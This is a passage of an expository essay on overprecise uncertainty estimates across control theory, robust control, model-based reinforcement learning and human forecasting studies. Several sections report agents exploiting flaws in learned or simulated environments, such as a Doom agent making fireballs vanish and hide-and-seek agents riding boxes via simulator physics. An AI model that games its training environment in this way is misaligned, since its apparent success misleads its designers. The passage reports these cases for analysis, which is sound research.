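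Brainard's formula also assumes a single action. With more than one, the controller can use a small burst of heating to measure the heater's unknown strength and then reach the target temperature exactly, provided the strength is fixed and nothing else disturbs the temperature. If the strength varies at random from one burst to the next, measuring it once doesn't help the controller predict the effect of the next burst.

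Central bankers often cite Brainard to justify small changes in interest rates, and Williams (2013), in *A Defense of Moderation in Monetary Policy*, applied his reasoning to uncertainty about the effects of policy. But Dupraz, Guilloux-Nefussi and Penalver (2020), in *A Pitfall of Cautiousness in Monetary Policy*, warn that this reasoning can make a central bank too cautious. The argument for acting less takes the expectations of firms and households as given, but those expectations may depend on how the bank is likely to act. Unlike a heater, an agent that deals with other agents might have the same problem.

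### When uncertainty calls for stronger action

The economist Roger Craine found an exception in 1979. If a controller is unsure how long a deviation will last or how much it will grow, it may need to act more strongly than it would if it were certain.

Suppose a controller can remove part of a deviation *z* today, at a cost equal to the square of the amount *u* that it removes. Whatever remains is then multiplied by a random number with mean 1 and standard deviation *s*, and the controller pays the square of the result. Its expected loss is

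*u*² + (1 + *s*²)(*z* − *u*)²

and the best action is

*u* = *z*(1 + *s*²)/(2 + *s*²)

With no uncertainty, the controller should remove half the deviation. With *s* = 1 it should remove two thirds, so a controller that ignores *s* corrects too little, and its loss is 12.5% larger than necessary. Uncertainty about persistence favours larger actions because it multiplies the deviation that remains, whereas uncertainty about an action's effect favours smaller ones because it multiplies the action itself.

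Söderström (2002), in *Monetary Policy with Uncertain Parameters*, found the same effect in a dynamic model. When the persistence of inflation is uncertain, a strong early response can reduce uncertainty about future inflation, whereas uncertainty about the other parameters makes the best response weaker. *Uncertainty About the Persistence of Inflation* (2023) lists several later models that confirm Craine's result. Brandao-Marques, Meeks and Nguyen (2024), in *Monetary Policy with Uncertain Inflation Persistence*, apply it to the euro area and conclude that the central bank should raise interest rates earlier when uncertainty about wages, profits and prices is high.

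Barlevy gives a different reason for acting strongly, which applies even if acting carries no penalty. A policymaker tries to offset a shock that keeps a fraction *ρ* of its size from one period to the next, using a response rule that can't change as evidence arrives. Misjudging a persistent shock does more harm because the resulting errors last longer. If *ρ* is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.9, the response that minimises the average loss is 0.82 times the last shock. A policymaker who treated the average value of *ρ* as certain would use 0.7, which is too weak.

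### Optimal controllers with almost no margin for error

A controller's stability margin is how far the real system can differ from its model before deviations from the target state grow instead of shrinking. A standard controller that minimises a quadratic cost and can measure the whole state exactly has a generous margin. It remains stable even if its actions are only a little more than half as strong as the model predicts.

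Most controllers have only partial, noisy measurements, so they usually estimate the state with a Kalman filter, which combines the model's prediction with each new measurement. Acting on the filter's estimate as if it were the true state is optimal when the model is correct, a result called certainty equivalence. But in 1978 the control engineer John Doyle proved that combining a controller with a Kalman filter in this way gives no guaranteed stability margin.

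Doyle's counterexample has two state variables, which change at the rates

*x*₁′ = *x*₁ + *x*₂ + *w*

*x*₂′ = *x*₂ + *mu* + *w*

where *w* is random noise and *u* is the control. The controller measures only *x*₁, with some error. The number *m* is the real strength of the control, which the model takes to be exactly 1.

The optimal controller multiplies its estimate of each variable by −*f* and adds the results to get *u*. After each measurement, the filter corrects its estimates by *d* times the surprise. Doyle showed that *f* = 2 + √(4 + *q*) and *d* = 2 + √(4 + *n*), where *q* is the weight on deviations relative to control effort and *n* is the assumed intensity of the noise. For the system to be stable, every coefficient of a certain polynomial must be positive. One of the coefficients is 1 + (1 − *m*)*df*, so the system is unstable whenever

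*m* > 1 + 1/(*df*)

When *q* and *n* are both 1, the system becomes unstable if the control is 5.6% stronger than the model assumes. It also becomes unstable if the control is about 8% weaker, according to the remaining stability conditions. When *q* and *n* are both 10,000, control that is 0.01% too strong makes the system unstable. The designer can make *f* and *d* arbitrarily large, so no positive margin holds for every such controller. But many individual designs have adequate margins, and Doyle advised testing each one.

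The controller in this example can have exactly the right variance for the noise in the system and in its measurements and still be overprecise about *m*, which it treats as having no variance. Assuming more noise elsewhere doesn't necessarily help. If *q* stays at 1 and the designer raises the assumed noise *n* from 1 to 10,000, the excess strength that the system can tolerate falls from 5.6% to 0.2%. Doyle thought that other kinds of fictitious noise might improve this margin.

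### How a filter comes to ignore its measurements

In each cycle, a Kalman filter predicts the next state and adds the variance of the process noise, which is the random change in the state between measurements. The resulting variance is *M*, and the variance of the measurement error is *R*. The filter then moves its estimate a fraction *M*/(*M* + *R*) of the way towards the new measurement, which reduces the estimate's variance to *MR*/(*M* + *R*).

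If the filter underestimates the process noise, it adds too little variance in each cycle. Its computed variance falls too far, so it gives the next measurement too little weight. The filter then keeps relying on its old estimate as the real state drifts away from it.

Anderson and Moore (1979) give an example of a filter that models the state as constant, although the state takes a random step with variance 1 between measurements. The initial uncertainty and the measurement errors also have variance 1. After *k* measurements, the filter reports a variance of 1/(*k* + 1), while its real error variance grows roughly in proportion to *k*. By calculation, after 100 measurements it reports a standard deviation of 0.10 when the true figure is 5.8, and it gives the hundredth measurement a weight of only 1%. A filter with the correct process noise would settle at a weight of 62% and a standard deviation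 of 0.79.

Engineers call it divergence when a filter's reported variance shrinks even though its estimate is wrong. Anderson and Moore describe such a filter as having "learned the wrong state". Anyone who checked only the reported variance would think the filter was working. A better test is to compare each measurement with the filter's prediction of it. If the model is right, the differences average zero, are uncorrelated over time and have the variance the filter calculates for them.

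Certainty equivalence doesn't protect a controller from filter divergence, because noise still affects the quality of the estimate even though it doesn't change the best response to a given estimate. A delivery robot with a diverged filter might still steer as if it were in the centre of the pavement several metres after leaving it.

The effect depends on which noise the filter understates. If it understates the measurement error, it gives new measurements too much weight, and the controller makes needless corrections in response to noise. If it understates every variance by the same factor, the weights don't change, so the estimates are as good as they would be with the correct variances, and only the reported uncertainty is wrong.

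Anderson and Moore's simplest remedies are to increase the assumed process noise or to give recent measurements more weight, which has the same effect. Weather forecasters use a related method called covariance inflation. A designer can also set a minimum weight for new measurements, or adjust the process noise whenever the prediction errors are larger than expected.

If the designer overstates the process noise, the measurement noise and the initial uncertainty, and the rest of the model is correct, the filter's real error variance is never larger than the variance it calculates. This isn't guaranteed if the model has other faults, such as an unmodelled bias or the wrong control strength in Doyle's example.

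### Planning for the worst model

Robust control allows for model error by choosing the action with the best worst-case outcome across a set of possible models. Barlevy applies this to Brainard's problem, replacing the mean and standard deviation of the policy's effect with a range of possible effects. The policymaker should divide the target by the midpoint of the range if every effect in it is positive, and do nothing if some are negative.

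The robust controller takes the full action *y* when the range is 0.1 to 1.9 but does nothing when it is −0.1 to 2.1, even though both ranges have a midpoint of 1. A range that is slightly too narrow can therefore turn inaction into full action. Barlevy also points out that the boundary is somewhat arbitrary, because it excludes some models almost identical to ones it includes.

The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent developed a smoother approach. An imaginary opponent can replace the planner's model *p* with any other distribution *r*, but pays a penalty for moving away from *p*. The penalty uses relative entropy, the average under *r* of log(*r*/*p*), which measures how easily data could distinguish the two distributions. If *U* is the plan's payoff, the planner scores the plan by the smallest possible value of

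E*ᵣ*[*U*] + *θ*E*ᵣ*[log(*r*/*p*)]

A small *θ* reduces the opponent's penalty for distorting the model, so the planner is more cautious. Hansen and Sargent call the version with a penalty the multiplier problem. *Robust Control and Model Misspecification* (Hansen, Sargent and colleagues, 2004) relates it to a problem in which the opponent can use any model within a fixed relative entropy of *p*. Robust Markov decision processes apply similar worst-case reasoning to sequential planning.

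The worst case has an exact formula. Let *Z* = E*ₚ*[e^(−*U*/*θ*)], and define a new distribution *p*\* = *p*e^(−*U*/*θ*)/*Z*, which makes bad outcomes more likely. Since log *p*\* = log *p* − *U*/*θ* − log *Z*, the planner's score is equal to

*θ*E*ᵣ*[log(*r*/*p*\*)] − *θ* log *Z*

The first term is *θ* times the relative entropy between *r* and *p*\*. It can't be negative, and it is zero when *r* = *p*\*. The opponent therefore chooses *p*\*, and the planner's score is

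−*θ* log E*ₚ*[e^(−*U*/*θ*)]

If *U* follows a bell curve with mean *μ* and variance *v*, then E*ₚ*[e^(−*U*/*θ*)] = e^(−*μ*/*θ* + *v*/(2*θ*²)), so the score is

*μ* − *v*/(2*θ*)

This is the mean-variance rule for investors, with a risk aversion of 1/*θ*. Hansen and Sargent likewise show that a planner who distrusts the model can behave exactly like one who trusts it but dislikes risk. In one of their examples, based on US data, a consumer who doubts a forecast of future income saves more, by the same amount as if the discount factor had risen from 0.9971 to 0.9995.

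### Why robustness inherits the model's overprecision

The penalty *v*/(2*θ*) depends on the planner's estimate of the variance. If that estimate is a quarter of the true variance, the penalty is a quarter of what it should be. A robust investor with a fixed *θ* therefore invests four times too much, as an ordinary risk-averse investor would.

A fixed limit on relative entropy has a similar weakness. Hansen and Sargent (2016), in *Constraint and Multiplier Preferences*, note that this version uses the same set of models for every plan. Suppose the limit is *η* and the believed standard deviation is *σ*. Shifting a bell curve's mean by *D* without changing its width has a relative entropy of *D*²/(2*σ*²), so the largest shift the opponent can make is

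*D* = *σ*√(2*η*)

The opponent couldn't lower the mean any further by also changing the width. The allowance is therefore proportional to the believed standard deviation, so an agent that halves its estimate of the standard deviation also halves its protection.

With a limit of 0.5, the delivery robot's allowance is one standard deviation. The robot estimates that the icy route takes 24 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 2 minutes, and that the dry route takes 30 minutes, with a standard deviation of 1. Its worst-case averages are therefore 26 and 31 minutes, so it takes the icy route. But the icy route's true standard deviation is 8 minutes, which raises its worst-case average to 32 minutes, so the robot should take the dry route.

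The true distribution for the icy route has a relative entropy of about 6.1 from the robot's model, far above the limit of 0.5. Raising the limit to 6.1 wouldn't change the robot's choice, because the allowance for the dry route would grow too. The limit would have to exceed 18 before the robot chose the dry route, and a limit that high would add more than six standard deviations to every forecast. Correcting the standard deviation is much more effective than raising the limit.

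The error can be extreme when an agent chooses how much to invest based only on the worst-case average return. Suppose the limit is 0.05 and a fund returns 5% a year more than cash, with a standard deviation of 20%. The allowance is 6.3%, which exceeds the 5% extra return, so the agent invests nothing. If it wrongly believes the standard deviation is 10%, the allowance falls to 3.2%, below the extra return, and the agent invests as much as it can borrow.

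The multiplier version doesn't have this jump, because its penalty grows with the square of the stake. But its worst-case score can become infinite when losses are quadratic. If the loss is *x*², where *x* follows a bell curve with mean zero, and *θ* is 4, the score is equivalent to a loss of 1.39 at a variance of 1. The score is infinite at a variance of 2, but an agent that believed the variance was 1 would still calculate 1.39 and see no sign of a problem.

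The dynamic models in Hansen and Sargent's 2004 paper have the same dependence on estimated volatility. The opponent shifts the mean of each random shock, and the model multiplies the shift by its estimate of volatility. If that estimate is zero, the opponent can't change the forecast.

### How much to distrust the model

*θ* has no obvious scale, so Hansen and Sargent choose it with a statistical test. They pick a value, work out the worst-case model and calculate how often someone with limited data would confuse that model with the original. *Robust hidden Markov LQG problems* (Hansen, Mayer and Sargent, 2010) applies this method to models with hidden states.

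To calculate the detection error probability, a designer simulates many datasets from each model, each as long as the real data. A likelihood-ratio test then picks the model under which each dataset is more probable. This probability is the average of the two rates at which the test picks the wrong model. If it is close to 50%, the models are almost indistinguishable. A value close to zero means that this much data is enough to tell them apart easily, so the planner has little reason to fear the worst-case model. The designer adjusts *θ* until the probability reaches a chosen level, such as 10%.

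In a simple case, the worst-case model shifts the mean of independent bell-curve observations by *c* standard deviations. With *T* observations, the detection error probability is then *Φ*(−*c*√*T*/2), where *Φ*(*x*) is the area under the standard bell curve to the left of *x*. For a probability of 10%, *c* is about 0.26 with 100 observations and 0.13 with 400, so the planner becomes less cautious as it collects data.

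QuantEcon's *Doubts or Variability?* describes how Barillas, Hansen and Sargent applied the method to asset prices and found that modest doubts about the model can replace very high risk aversion. An investor can judge the method's abstract penalty by asking whether the available data could rule out the feared model.

But the simulations use the planner's own variance. Suppose the true standard deviation is twice what the planner believes. The planner then measures a shift of 0.26 true standard deviations as 0.51, and with 100 observations it calculates a detection error probability of about 0.5% instead of 10%. It rules out the shift because it thinks it would have noticed it, although it couldn't reliably detect the shift from the real data.

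Both simulated models can be wrong in the same way, and simulating more datasets would only estimate the wrong probability more precisely. The designer therefore needs to measure the model's forecast errors against real outcomes before choosing *θ*, as engineers do when they check a filter for divergence.

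## Experiments with learned models of the environment

A planner that checks its plans only against its own model can't detect that the model's predictions are too narrow. Several research groups have therefore trained a world model, varied the spread of its predictions, had an agent plan with it, and run the plans in the environment the model imitated. Narrow predictions often led to much worse results. But most of these experiments changed the average prediction along with the spread, and in some of them the treatment of uncertainty made little difference.

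### Learning to play Doom inside a model

*Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) trained an agent to play a level of the video game *Doom* in which monsters across a room shoot fireballs at the player. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100 (about a minute), and an average above 750 counts as solving the level. A separate agent that moved at random played 10,000 games to provide data for training two neural networks. The first network learned to compress each frame into 64 numbers. The second learned to predict the next 64 numbers, and whether the player would die, from the current ones and the player's move. Together the networks formed a playable imitation of the level, and the trained agent practised only in that imitation.

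The second network's forecast is a mixture of bell curves, so different curves can represent different events, such as a monster shooting or not shooting. A setting called the temperature controls how random the imitation is. Usually, a temperature of *τ* multiplies each curve's variance by *τ*, raises each curve's probability to the power 1/*τ*, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. If the network gives a monster a 10% chance of shooting, that chance rises to 13% at a temperature of 1.15, and falls to 1.2% at 0.5 and to about 3 in 10 billion at 0.1.

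Ha and Schmidhuber trained agents at five temperatures. They then tested them in the real game, using 100 runs for each temperature according to a preprint of the same work. The figures after the ± signs are standard deviations:

| Temperature | Score in the model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
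| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random policy | – | 210 ± 108 |

At the two lowest temperatures, the agent survived almost to the end in the model but did slightly worse than random play in the real game. Its best real score came at a temperature of 1.15, where the model was harder than the real game. At 1.30, its real score was about a third lower than at 1.15 because the extra noise made the model too hard to learn from. The scores at 1.30 also varied much less from game to game, so that policy might still be preferable if the main aim is to avoid bad games.

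The agent's behavior in early experiments was an example of model exploitation. It moved in a way that kept the model's monsters from firing during some games, and if a fireball began to form, the agent's movements made it vanish. These movements have no such effect in the real game. The agent could see the prediction network's internal state as well as the compressed frame, which made it easier to learn how to manipulate the network. At a temperature of 0.10, the monsters never fired whatever the agent did, so it didn't need to search for errors.

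The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of variance. In the example of the monster with a 10% chance of shooting, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 removes almost nine tenths of the expected fireballs, so the model underestimates both the average danger and its variance. Raising the temperature adds fireballs, and the agent may have done better at 1.15 because it practised against more of them. Changing the temperature also doesn't correct the model's false certainty about death. The model ends a game only if the predicted chance of death is above 50%, so a move with a predicted 40% chance of death is always safe in the model. Ha and Schmidhuber found this cutoff more stable than drawing the outcome at random.

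### Swinging up a pendulum

An earlier method, PILCO, plans with a Gaussian process. *Gaussian Processes for Data-Efficient Learning in Robotics and Control* (Deisenroth, Fox and Rasmussen, 2015) explains that long forecasts soon leave the region where the agent has data, and that functions which fit the data equally well can disagree there. A model that keeps only one of these functions makes an essentially arbitrary prediction with full confidence. PILCO instead averages over all the plausible functions. It predicts a distribution of states for the next 2.5 seconds, adjusts its policy to reduce the expected cost, tries the policy, adds the new data to its model and repeats.

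Deisenroth and colleagues compared two ways of passing uncertainty from one step to the next. Moment matching computes the exact mean and variance of the next state, given the distribution of the current one. Linearisation replaces the learned function with its tangent line at the current state's mean. Linearisation is five to ten times faster but can underestimate the variance. Suppose the current state follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and the next state is its square. The next state has mean 1 and variance 2. The tangent at 0 is horizontal, so linearisation gives a mean and variance of 0.

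In one simulated task, the agent had to swing up a pendulum attached to a moving cart and balance it. With up to 37.5 seconds of experience, agents that used moment matching succeeded in about 95% of tests and those that used linearisation in about 83%. On a harder task with a two-jointed pendulum and up to 75 seconds of experience, the rates were about 95% and 80%. Linearisation's narrower forecasts were accompanied by more failures, but it also shifts the mean, as the squaring example shows, so the difference can't be attributed to variance alone.

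PILCO's cost function suggests how narrow forecasts can do harm without making an agent reckless. The cost depends on the distance *d* between the pendulum's tip and its target, and it is almost flat when the tip is far away. In one dimension, if the forecast has standard deviation *s*, the expected cost is

1 − [*c*/√(*c*² + *s*²)] × e^(−*d*²/(2(*c*² + *s*²)))

where *c* sets the width of the low-cost region and is 0.25 metres in the cart task. The tip of a hanging pendulum is 1 metre from its target. At that distance, moving the average forecast closer reduces the expected cost at a rate of 0.29 per metre if *s* is half a metre, but only 0.005 per metre if *s* is zero. A planner that uses only the mean forecast therefore gets almost no guidance on how to improve.

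When the tip is far from the target, a wide forecast includes some chance of success, and Deisenroth and colleagues point out that this leads the agent to explore states it knows little about. Close to the target, a wide forecast raises the expected cost, so the agent prefers actions with predictable results. An agent whose forecasts are too narrow loses this incentive to explore, so it may never collect the data that would correct its model.

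### Particles and ensembles

Gaussian processes become slow with large datasets and many variables. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua, Calandra and colleagues, 2018) introduced PETS, a method that uses an ensemble of five neural networks instead. Each network trains on its own random resample of the data and predicts a mean and a variance for the next state. The predicted variance represents aleatoric uncertainty, and disagreement among the networks represents epistemic uncertainty.

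To score a sequence of actions, PETS makes 20 copies of the current state, called particles, and assigns each one to a network. The network predicts a distribution for the particle's next state, and PETS draws one state from it. PETS repeats this for every action in the sequence and averages the rewards over all the particles. The agent searches for the sequence with the highest average, carries out only its first action, and then plans again.

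Chua and colleagues tried two versions, one in which each particle keeps the same network for the whole plan and one in which it gets a randomly chosen network at every step. Changing networks lets their errors partly cancel over the plan, which makes the forecast too narrow, as happened with the delivery robot's forecast for the icy route. Keeping one network per particle avoids this and lets the planner separate the two kinds of uncertainty, because particles that share a network differ only through predicted noise.

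The tests used four simulated tasks, including the cart and pendulum, a robot arm and a running animal called the half-cheetah. Ensembles of networks that predicted variances did best on every task except the cart. Methods that represented only one kind of uncertainty, either a single network with predicted variances or an ensemble without them, were close behind. A single network that represented neither kind did worst. The method of carrying uncertainty through the plan mattered much less, even though one option was to plan on the average forecast alone.

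Neither comparison isolates the effect of variance, because an ensemble's average prediction is often more accurate than a single network's, and a network that predicts variances gives less weight to noisy data, which also changes its mean predictions. The comparison of planning methods comes closer, since it can use the same type of model throughout. But each agent collects its own data as it learns, so agents that plan differently end up with different models.

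Two features of PETS also limit the damage from forecasts that are too narrow many steps ahead. It replans after every action, so it can correct an error before the error has grown for long, and it maximises average reward, which does not directly penalise spread. Replanning would help much less if the agent's first action were irreversible.

Ignoring uncertainty did more harm in two further tests. On the half-cheetah, when Chua and colleagues set the planning horizon too long, planning without uncertainty worked poorly, but planning with particles still worked. As the particles spread out, the average distant reward depends less on the agent's actions, so rewards the model can't predict have little effect on which actions the planner chooses. In a version of the cart task with random noise added to the agent's actions, agents generally needed both an ensemble and a planner that carried uncertainty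 forward to perform consistently.

### How a trained variance goes wrong

PETS learns its variances by minimising a loss that, for one variable, is

(*y* − *μ*)²/*σ*² + log *σ*²

where *y* is the actual outcome and *μ* and *σ*² are the predicted mean and variance. If *σ*² is too small, the first term grows, and if it is too large, the second term does. The average loss is lowest when *σ*² equals the average squared error.

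Training constrains a network's predicted variance only where there are data. Chua and colleagues found that the variance sometimes fell to zero or grew towards infinity on unfamiliar states. They fixed this by keeping it between the lowest and highest values it took on the training data. These limits rule out complete certainty, but they also prevent a network from predicting more noise in an unfamiliar situation than in the noisiest familiar one, so only disagreement among the networks can indicate greater danger.

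A different loss can make the variance collapse everywhere. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) reproduces a neural world model for robots whose training code draws a sample from the predicted bell curve and squares its distance from the actual outcome. The expected loss is

(*μ* − *y*)² + *σ*²

which is lowest at *σ* = 0, whatever the mean and however noisy the environment. Later work with the same model had interpreted its low predicted noise as a sign that the environment contained little randomness, but the loss would reward that prediction in any environment. In 81 training runs, the gap between the upper and lower limits on *σ* moved at the ordinary speed of the training algorithm, and a corrected loss reversed its direction. More training makes this kind of overprecision worse, so a designer needs to compare the predicted variance with actual errors before a planner relies on it.

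### A ball through the bottom of a cup

Later experiments were less favourable to ensembles. In *Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents*, Lutter, Hasenclever and colleagues (2021) trained world models on fixed datasets of 500 episodes from each of five simulated systems. They then ran the same planner with either a learned model or the true simulator, so they could tell which of the planner's mistakes came from the learned model.

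In one task, a ball hangs from a cup on a string and the agent has to swing it into the cup. The planner repeatedly tried to get the ball in through the bottom. The learned model predicted collisions between the ball and the cup when it was given a series of actions, but when the planner searched for the best actions, it found a series for which the model predicted no collision. A test on ordinary sequences of actions could have missed this fault.

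The planner rarely overestimated its reward with the true simulator, but it often did with learned models. The problem was worst with a simulated humanoid, where the planner overestimated its reward at almost every step and found actions that, according to the model, let the body float in mid-air. None of the learned models that Lutter and colleagues tried was good enough to control the humanoid.

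These failures occurred even though the planner used ensembles of five networks, kept the same network throughout each imagined trajectory and averaged the rewards. A plan can still exploit the networks' errors after averaging. If three of the five networks wrongly predict that the ball can pass through the cup, a plan that relies on this error averages 60% of the full reward and beats a realistic plan with a 50% chance of success. If all five networks share the error, which is likely where the data represent the cup's edges poorly, the plan gets the full predicted reward.

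Ensembles still helped. For networks without predicted noise, they doubled the reward in the cup task and raised it by up to 20% in the others, though using more than five networks added little. But Lutter and colleagues concluded that ensembles are not enough to prevent exploitation.

Lutter and colleagues partly revised the PETS finding that networks do better when they predict variances. The finding held when both types of network learned to predict one step ahead. But networks without predicted variances did as well or better after training on their errors over several steps, with three to five steps working best. In one test, the researchers took models trained on a walking robot and used them to make it run. The ensemble without predicted variances scored 504 and the one with them scored 301, compared with 590 for the true simulator.

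The simulators had no randomness, so the correct aleatoric variance was zero. The networks that predicted noise had a minimum standard deviation, and Lutter and colleagues suggest that this extra spread was one of their main benefits, since it makes a model harder to exploit. If so, overestimating the randomness partly made up for missing epistemic uncertainty. The comparison doesn't isolate this effect, because the two types of network also differed in training loss and other settings.

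Greater accuracy didn't reliably produce better plans either. In the cup task, the planner earned a high reward only with a coarse model that predicted in steps of about a twentieth of a second, even though this model's squared error was about ten times that of a model with steps of a fiftieth of a second. The planner needed a model in which the ball couldn't pass through the cup, even if it didn't predict exactly how the ball would bounce.

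### Recent tests

*Learning from World Feedback* (2026) also found that more accurate predictions didn't lead to better plans. It compared four well-calibrated world models whose prediction errors differed widely. Equivalence tests showed that the differences in the quality of their plans were smaller than a chosen margin with each of four planners. For one model, increasing the training data from 25 to 400 episodes cut the squared error by a factor of 3.4 but left the reward statistically unchanged. On tasks where prediction error matters this little, a moderate error in the variance might not matter either. But all four models were well calibrated, so the experiment doesn't show how a model that underestimates its variance would affect planning.

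*Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026) tested whether a planner needs to account for uncertainty. Its planner subtracts a small penalty from a plan's score when several estimates of the plan's long-run value disagree. Removing the penalty from fully trained agents lowered the score from 596 to 583 on a swinging two-link pendulum and from 531 to 524 on a running humanoid, both well within the variation between training runs. The penalty mattered more when agents also used it during training. Adding it to an existing planner, TD-MPC2, lowered its scores in all three groups of tasks.

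These results concern how the planner responds to disagreement among the value estimates, not how wide the world model's forecasts are. When the value estimates share an error, the penalty is already very small, so removing it makes little difference.

A more direct experiment would take one trained model, keep its mean predictions unchanged, and multiply its standard deviations by a half, one and two. The same planner would use each version in the same environment. This would still hold the mean fixed for only one step. When the dynamics are nonlinear, a wider spread in one state changes the average of the next, as it did in the squaring example. A clean test over many steps therefore needs linear dynamics or a separate check on how far the means have moved.

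*Analytic Planning under Uncertainty with Moment Closure* (2026) leaves the environment's dynamics unchanged and adds a controlled amount of noise to what the agent observes, to isolate the effect of carrying uncertainty through the plan. The noise follows a bell curve, as the learned model assumes, so that errors in the model don't distort the comparison. But overprecision is such an error, so testing it would require a further step in which the agent assumed less noise than there was.

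### What simulated tasks leave out

In nearly all these experiments, the "real" environment was another computer program, and programs have flaws of their own. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) retells the Doom story and describes an experiment in which two teams of agents played hide-and-seek in MuJoCo, the physics simulator that PETS also used. The seekers learned to ride on top of boxes by applying force to themselves, which the simulator allowed. The hiders pushed ramps through the walls so the seekers couldn't use them. A plan can therefore transfer perfectly from a learned model to the simulator and still depend on something no physical robot could do.

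PILCO has more direct support because Deisenroth and colleagues also used it to control two physical systems. This shows the method can work on hardware, but they compared moment matching with linearisation in simulation.

Failures in simulated tasks also do little harm. An agent that drops the pendulum or dies in Doom can start again with data from the failed attempt, whereas the delivery robot might destroy itself on its first icy morning. The laws of motion in a simulator also usually stay fixed, so the agent doesn't meet unexpected events like the burst water mains or blocked pavements that a model of a real city leaves out.

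Average scores over a few runs are also a poor guide to rare disasters, where understated variance reduces safety margins the most. A policy that fails disastrously once in 1,000 games has about a 90% chance of completing 100 test games without such a failure.

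## Studies of people and firms

Researchers can ask a person for a best guess and a range separately, then observe what that person does with money, time or stock. This lets them distinguish overprecision from optimism in the same person, which most of the experiments with learned models couldn't do. But people may not act on the ranges they state.

### Finance chiefs and the stock market

For *Managerial Miscalibration* (2013), Ben-David, Graham and Harvey surveyed finance executives, most of them chief financial officers of US companies, every quarter from June 2001 to March 2011. Each executive forecast the next year's return on the S&P 500. They also gave a low figure, with a 1-in-10 chance that the return would be lower, and a high figure, with a 1-in-10 chance that it would be higher. The return fell inside this 80% interval in only 36% of more than 13,300 forecasts.

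The executives' average interval was 14.5 percentage points wide, while the middle 80% of annual returns since 1950 spanned 42.2 points. The intervals contained the actual return 59% of the time in the calm years from 2003 to 2006. In quarters when option prices implied unusually high volatility, the executives widened their intervals, but not by enough, and the share containing the actual return fell to 23%.

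The thousands of answers cover only about ten years of outcomes, because everyone in a given survey was forecasting the same return and one-year forecasts made a quarter apart overlap. After allowing for the overlap, Ben-David and colleagues put the standard error of the coverage at 7.8 points, so the 36% they found is still far below 80%. They also cite a study of Japanese chief executives that found the same coverage.

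Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues (2020), in *The Persistence of Miscalibration*, extended the US survey to 2017 and found that only 24% of the intervals in the newer data contained the actual return. The mean forecast and the mean return were both about 5%, so the forecasts weren't optimistic on average. But the actual standard deviation of returns was 17.1%, while the executives' intervals implied 5.5%. If returns follow a bell curve with the actual standard deviation, an interval of average width centred on the true mean would contain about 32% of them. Over the whole period, 31.5% of the executives' intervals contained the actual return, so narrow intervals alone can account for the misses.

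Executives learned from their misses, but slowly. After a return fell outside an executive's interval, the next interval was almost 15% wider on average, an increase of only 2 points. The first miss added 3 points, and by the ninth the effect had disappeared. The executives who were most overprecise at the start widened their intervals by 3.2% after a miss, compared with 23.7% for the least overprecise.

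Boutros and colleagues show that a Bayesian who starts out too sure of the variance would behave in a similar way. Suppose a forecaster believes the standard deviation is 5.5%, with as much conviction as if they had seen *n* years of data, and the return then misses their forecast by 17.1 points. Their new variance estimate is

(*n* × 5.5² + 17.1²)/(*n* + 1)

The estimated standard deviation rises by 34% if *n* is 10 and by 4% if *n* is 100. A forecaster can therefore update correctly and remain overprecise for decades.

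### Do overprecise executives take more risk?

Ben-David and colleagues matched some of the executives to their companies' accounts. They ranked each executive's overprecision against that of others in the same survey, and controlled for optimism, industry and features of the company. Companies whose executives were one standard deviation more overprecise in their ten-year forecasts invested, on average, an extra 0.6% of their assets a year, when mean investment was 8.7%. The same difference in one-year forecasts was associated with 1.3 percentage points more debt as a share of assets, when the mean was 22.5%.

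Both results agree with the theory, but the effects are small and depend on the forecast horizon. Overprecision about the next year had no statistically significant link with investment, and overprecision about the next ten years had none with debt.

These correlations can't prove that narrow forecasts cause risky policies. A company that already plans to expand may hire a confident finance chief, or a bold personality may lead an executive both to state narrow ranges and to borrow. To see which way the effect ran, Ben-David and colleagues compared each company's policies in the two years before and after a new finance chief arrived. Investment rose by 0.7 points more when the new chief's ten-year forecasts were one standard deviation more overprecise, but this was only marginally significant, and debt showed no clear change. Even in this comparison, the board may have chosen the executive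 to carry out a plan it had already made.

### Choosing a safety margin

An experimenter can avoid the problem of who hires whom by setting the payoffs. In *A Behavioral Demonstration of Overconfidence in Judgment* (Mannes and Moore, 2013), people estimated the high temperature in their city on past dates. According to Mannes and Moore's description, reproduced in Curry's *I know I'm right* (2013), participants in one condition won lottery tickets if their estimate was within a set distance of the truth in either direction. In another, they won only if exactly right or slightly too high, and in a third, only if exactly right or slightly too low. The first condition measured how much people knew, and the other two gave them a reason to add a safety margin, as a traveller does by leaving early for a flight.

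Suppose a person wins if their estimate is between 0 and 6 degrees too high, and they believe their errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of half a degree. They would then expect to win 98% of the time by adding one degree to their best guess. If the true standard deviation is 3 degrees, adding one degree wins 58% of the time, while adding 3 degrees would win 68%.

Mannes and Moore's participants shifted their estimates in the right direction but not far enough, and larger shifts would have earned them significantly more. A small shift doesn't by itself measure how narrow a person's beliefs are, because with bell-curve errors and a fixed prize, the best shift is half the width of the winning range whatever the standard deviation. Some people may also dislike moving away from their best guess. But the shifts of people whose 90% intervals were most overprecise also tended to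 fall furthest short.

The feedback results are stronger evidence because the experimenters controlled what participants learned about their errors. People who received no feedback were the most overprecise, and accurate feedback reduced the bias without removing it. The Association for Psychological Science's *People Are Overly Confident in Their Own Knowledge, Despite Errors* reports that only feedback that exaggerated the errors by a factor of 2.5 counteracted the bias.

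*Overconfidence in an Objective Anticipatory Motor Task* tested timing rather than factual knowledge and found a similar failure. People had to press a key at the same moment as a predictable visual event, and sometimes paid a penalty for being too early or too late. They behaved as if their timing varied less than it did, which reduced their winnings.

### Ordering too much and too little

Shopkeepers have to choose a margin whenever they order goods that won't keep. In the newsvendor problem, a seller orders newspapers before knowing the day's demand, and unsold copies are worthless. If each copy costs *c* and sells for *p*, the seller should order enough for the chance of meeting all demand to equal (*p* − *c*)/*p*. For demand that follows a bell curve with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, the best order is

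*μ* + *zσ*

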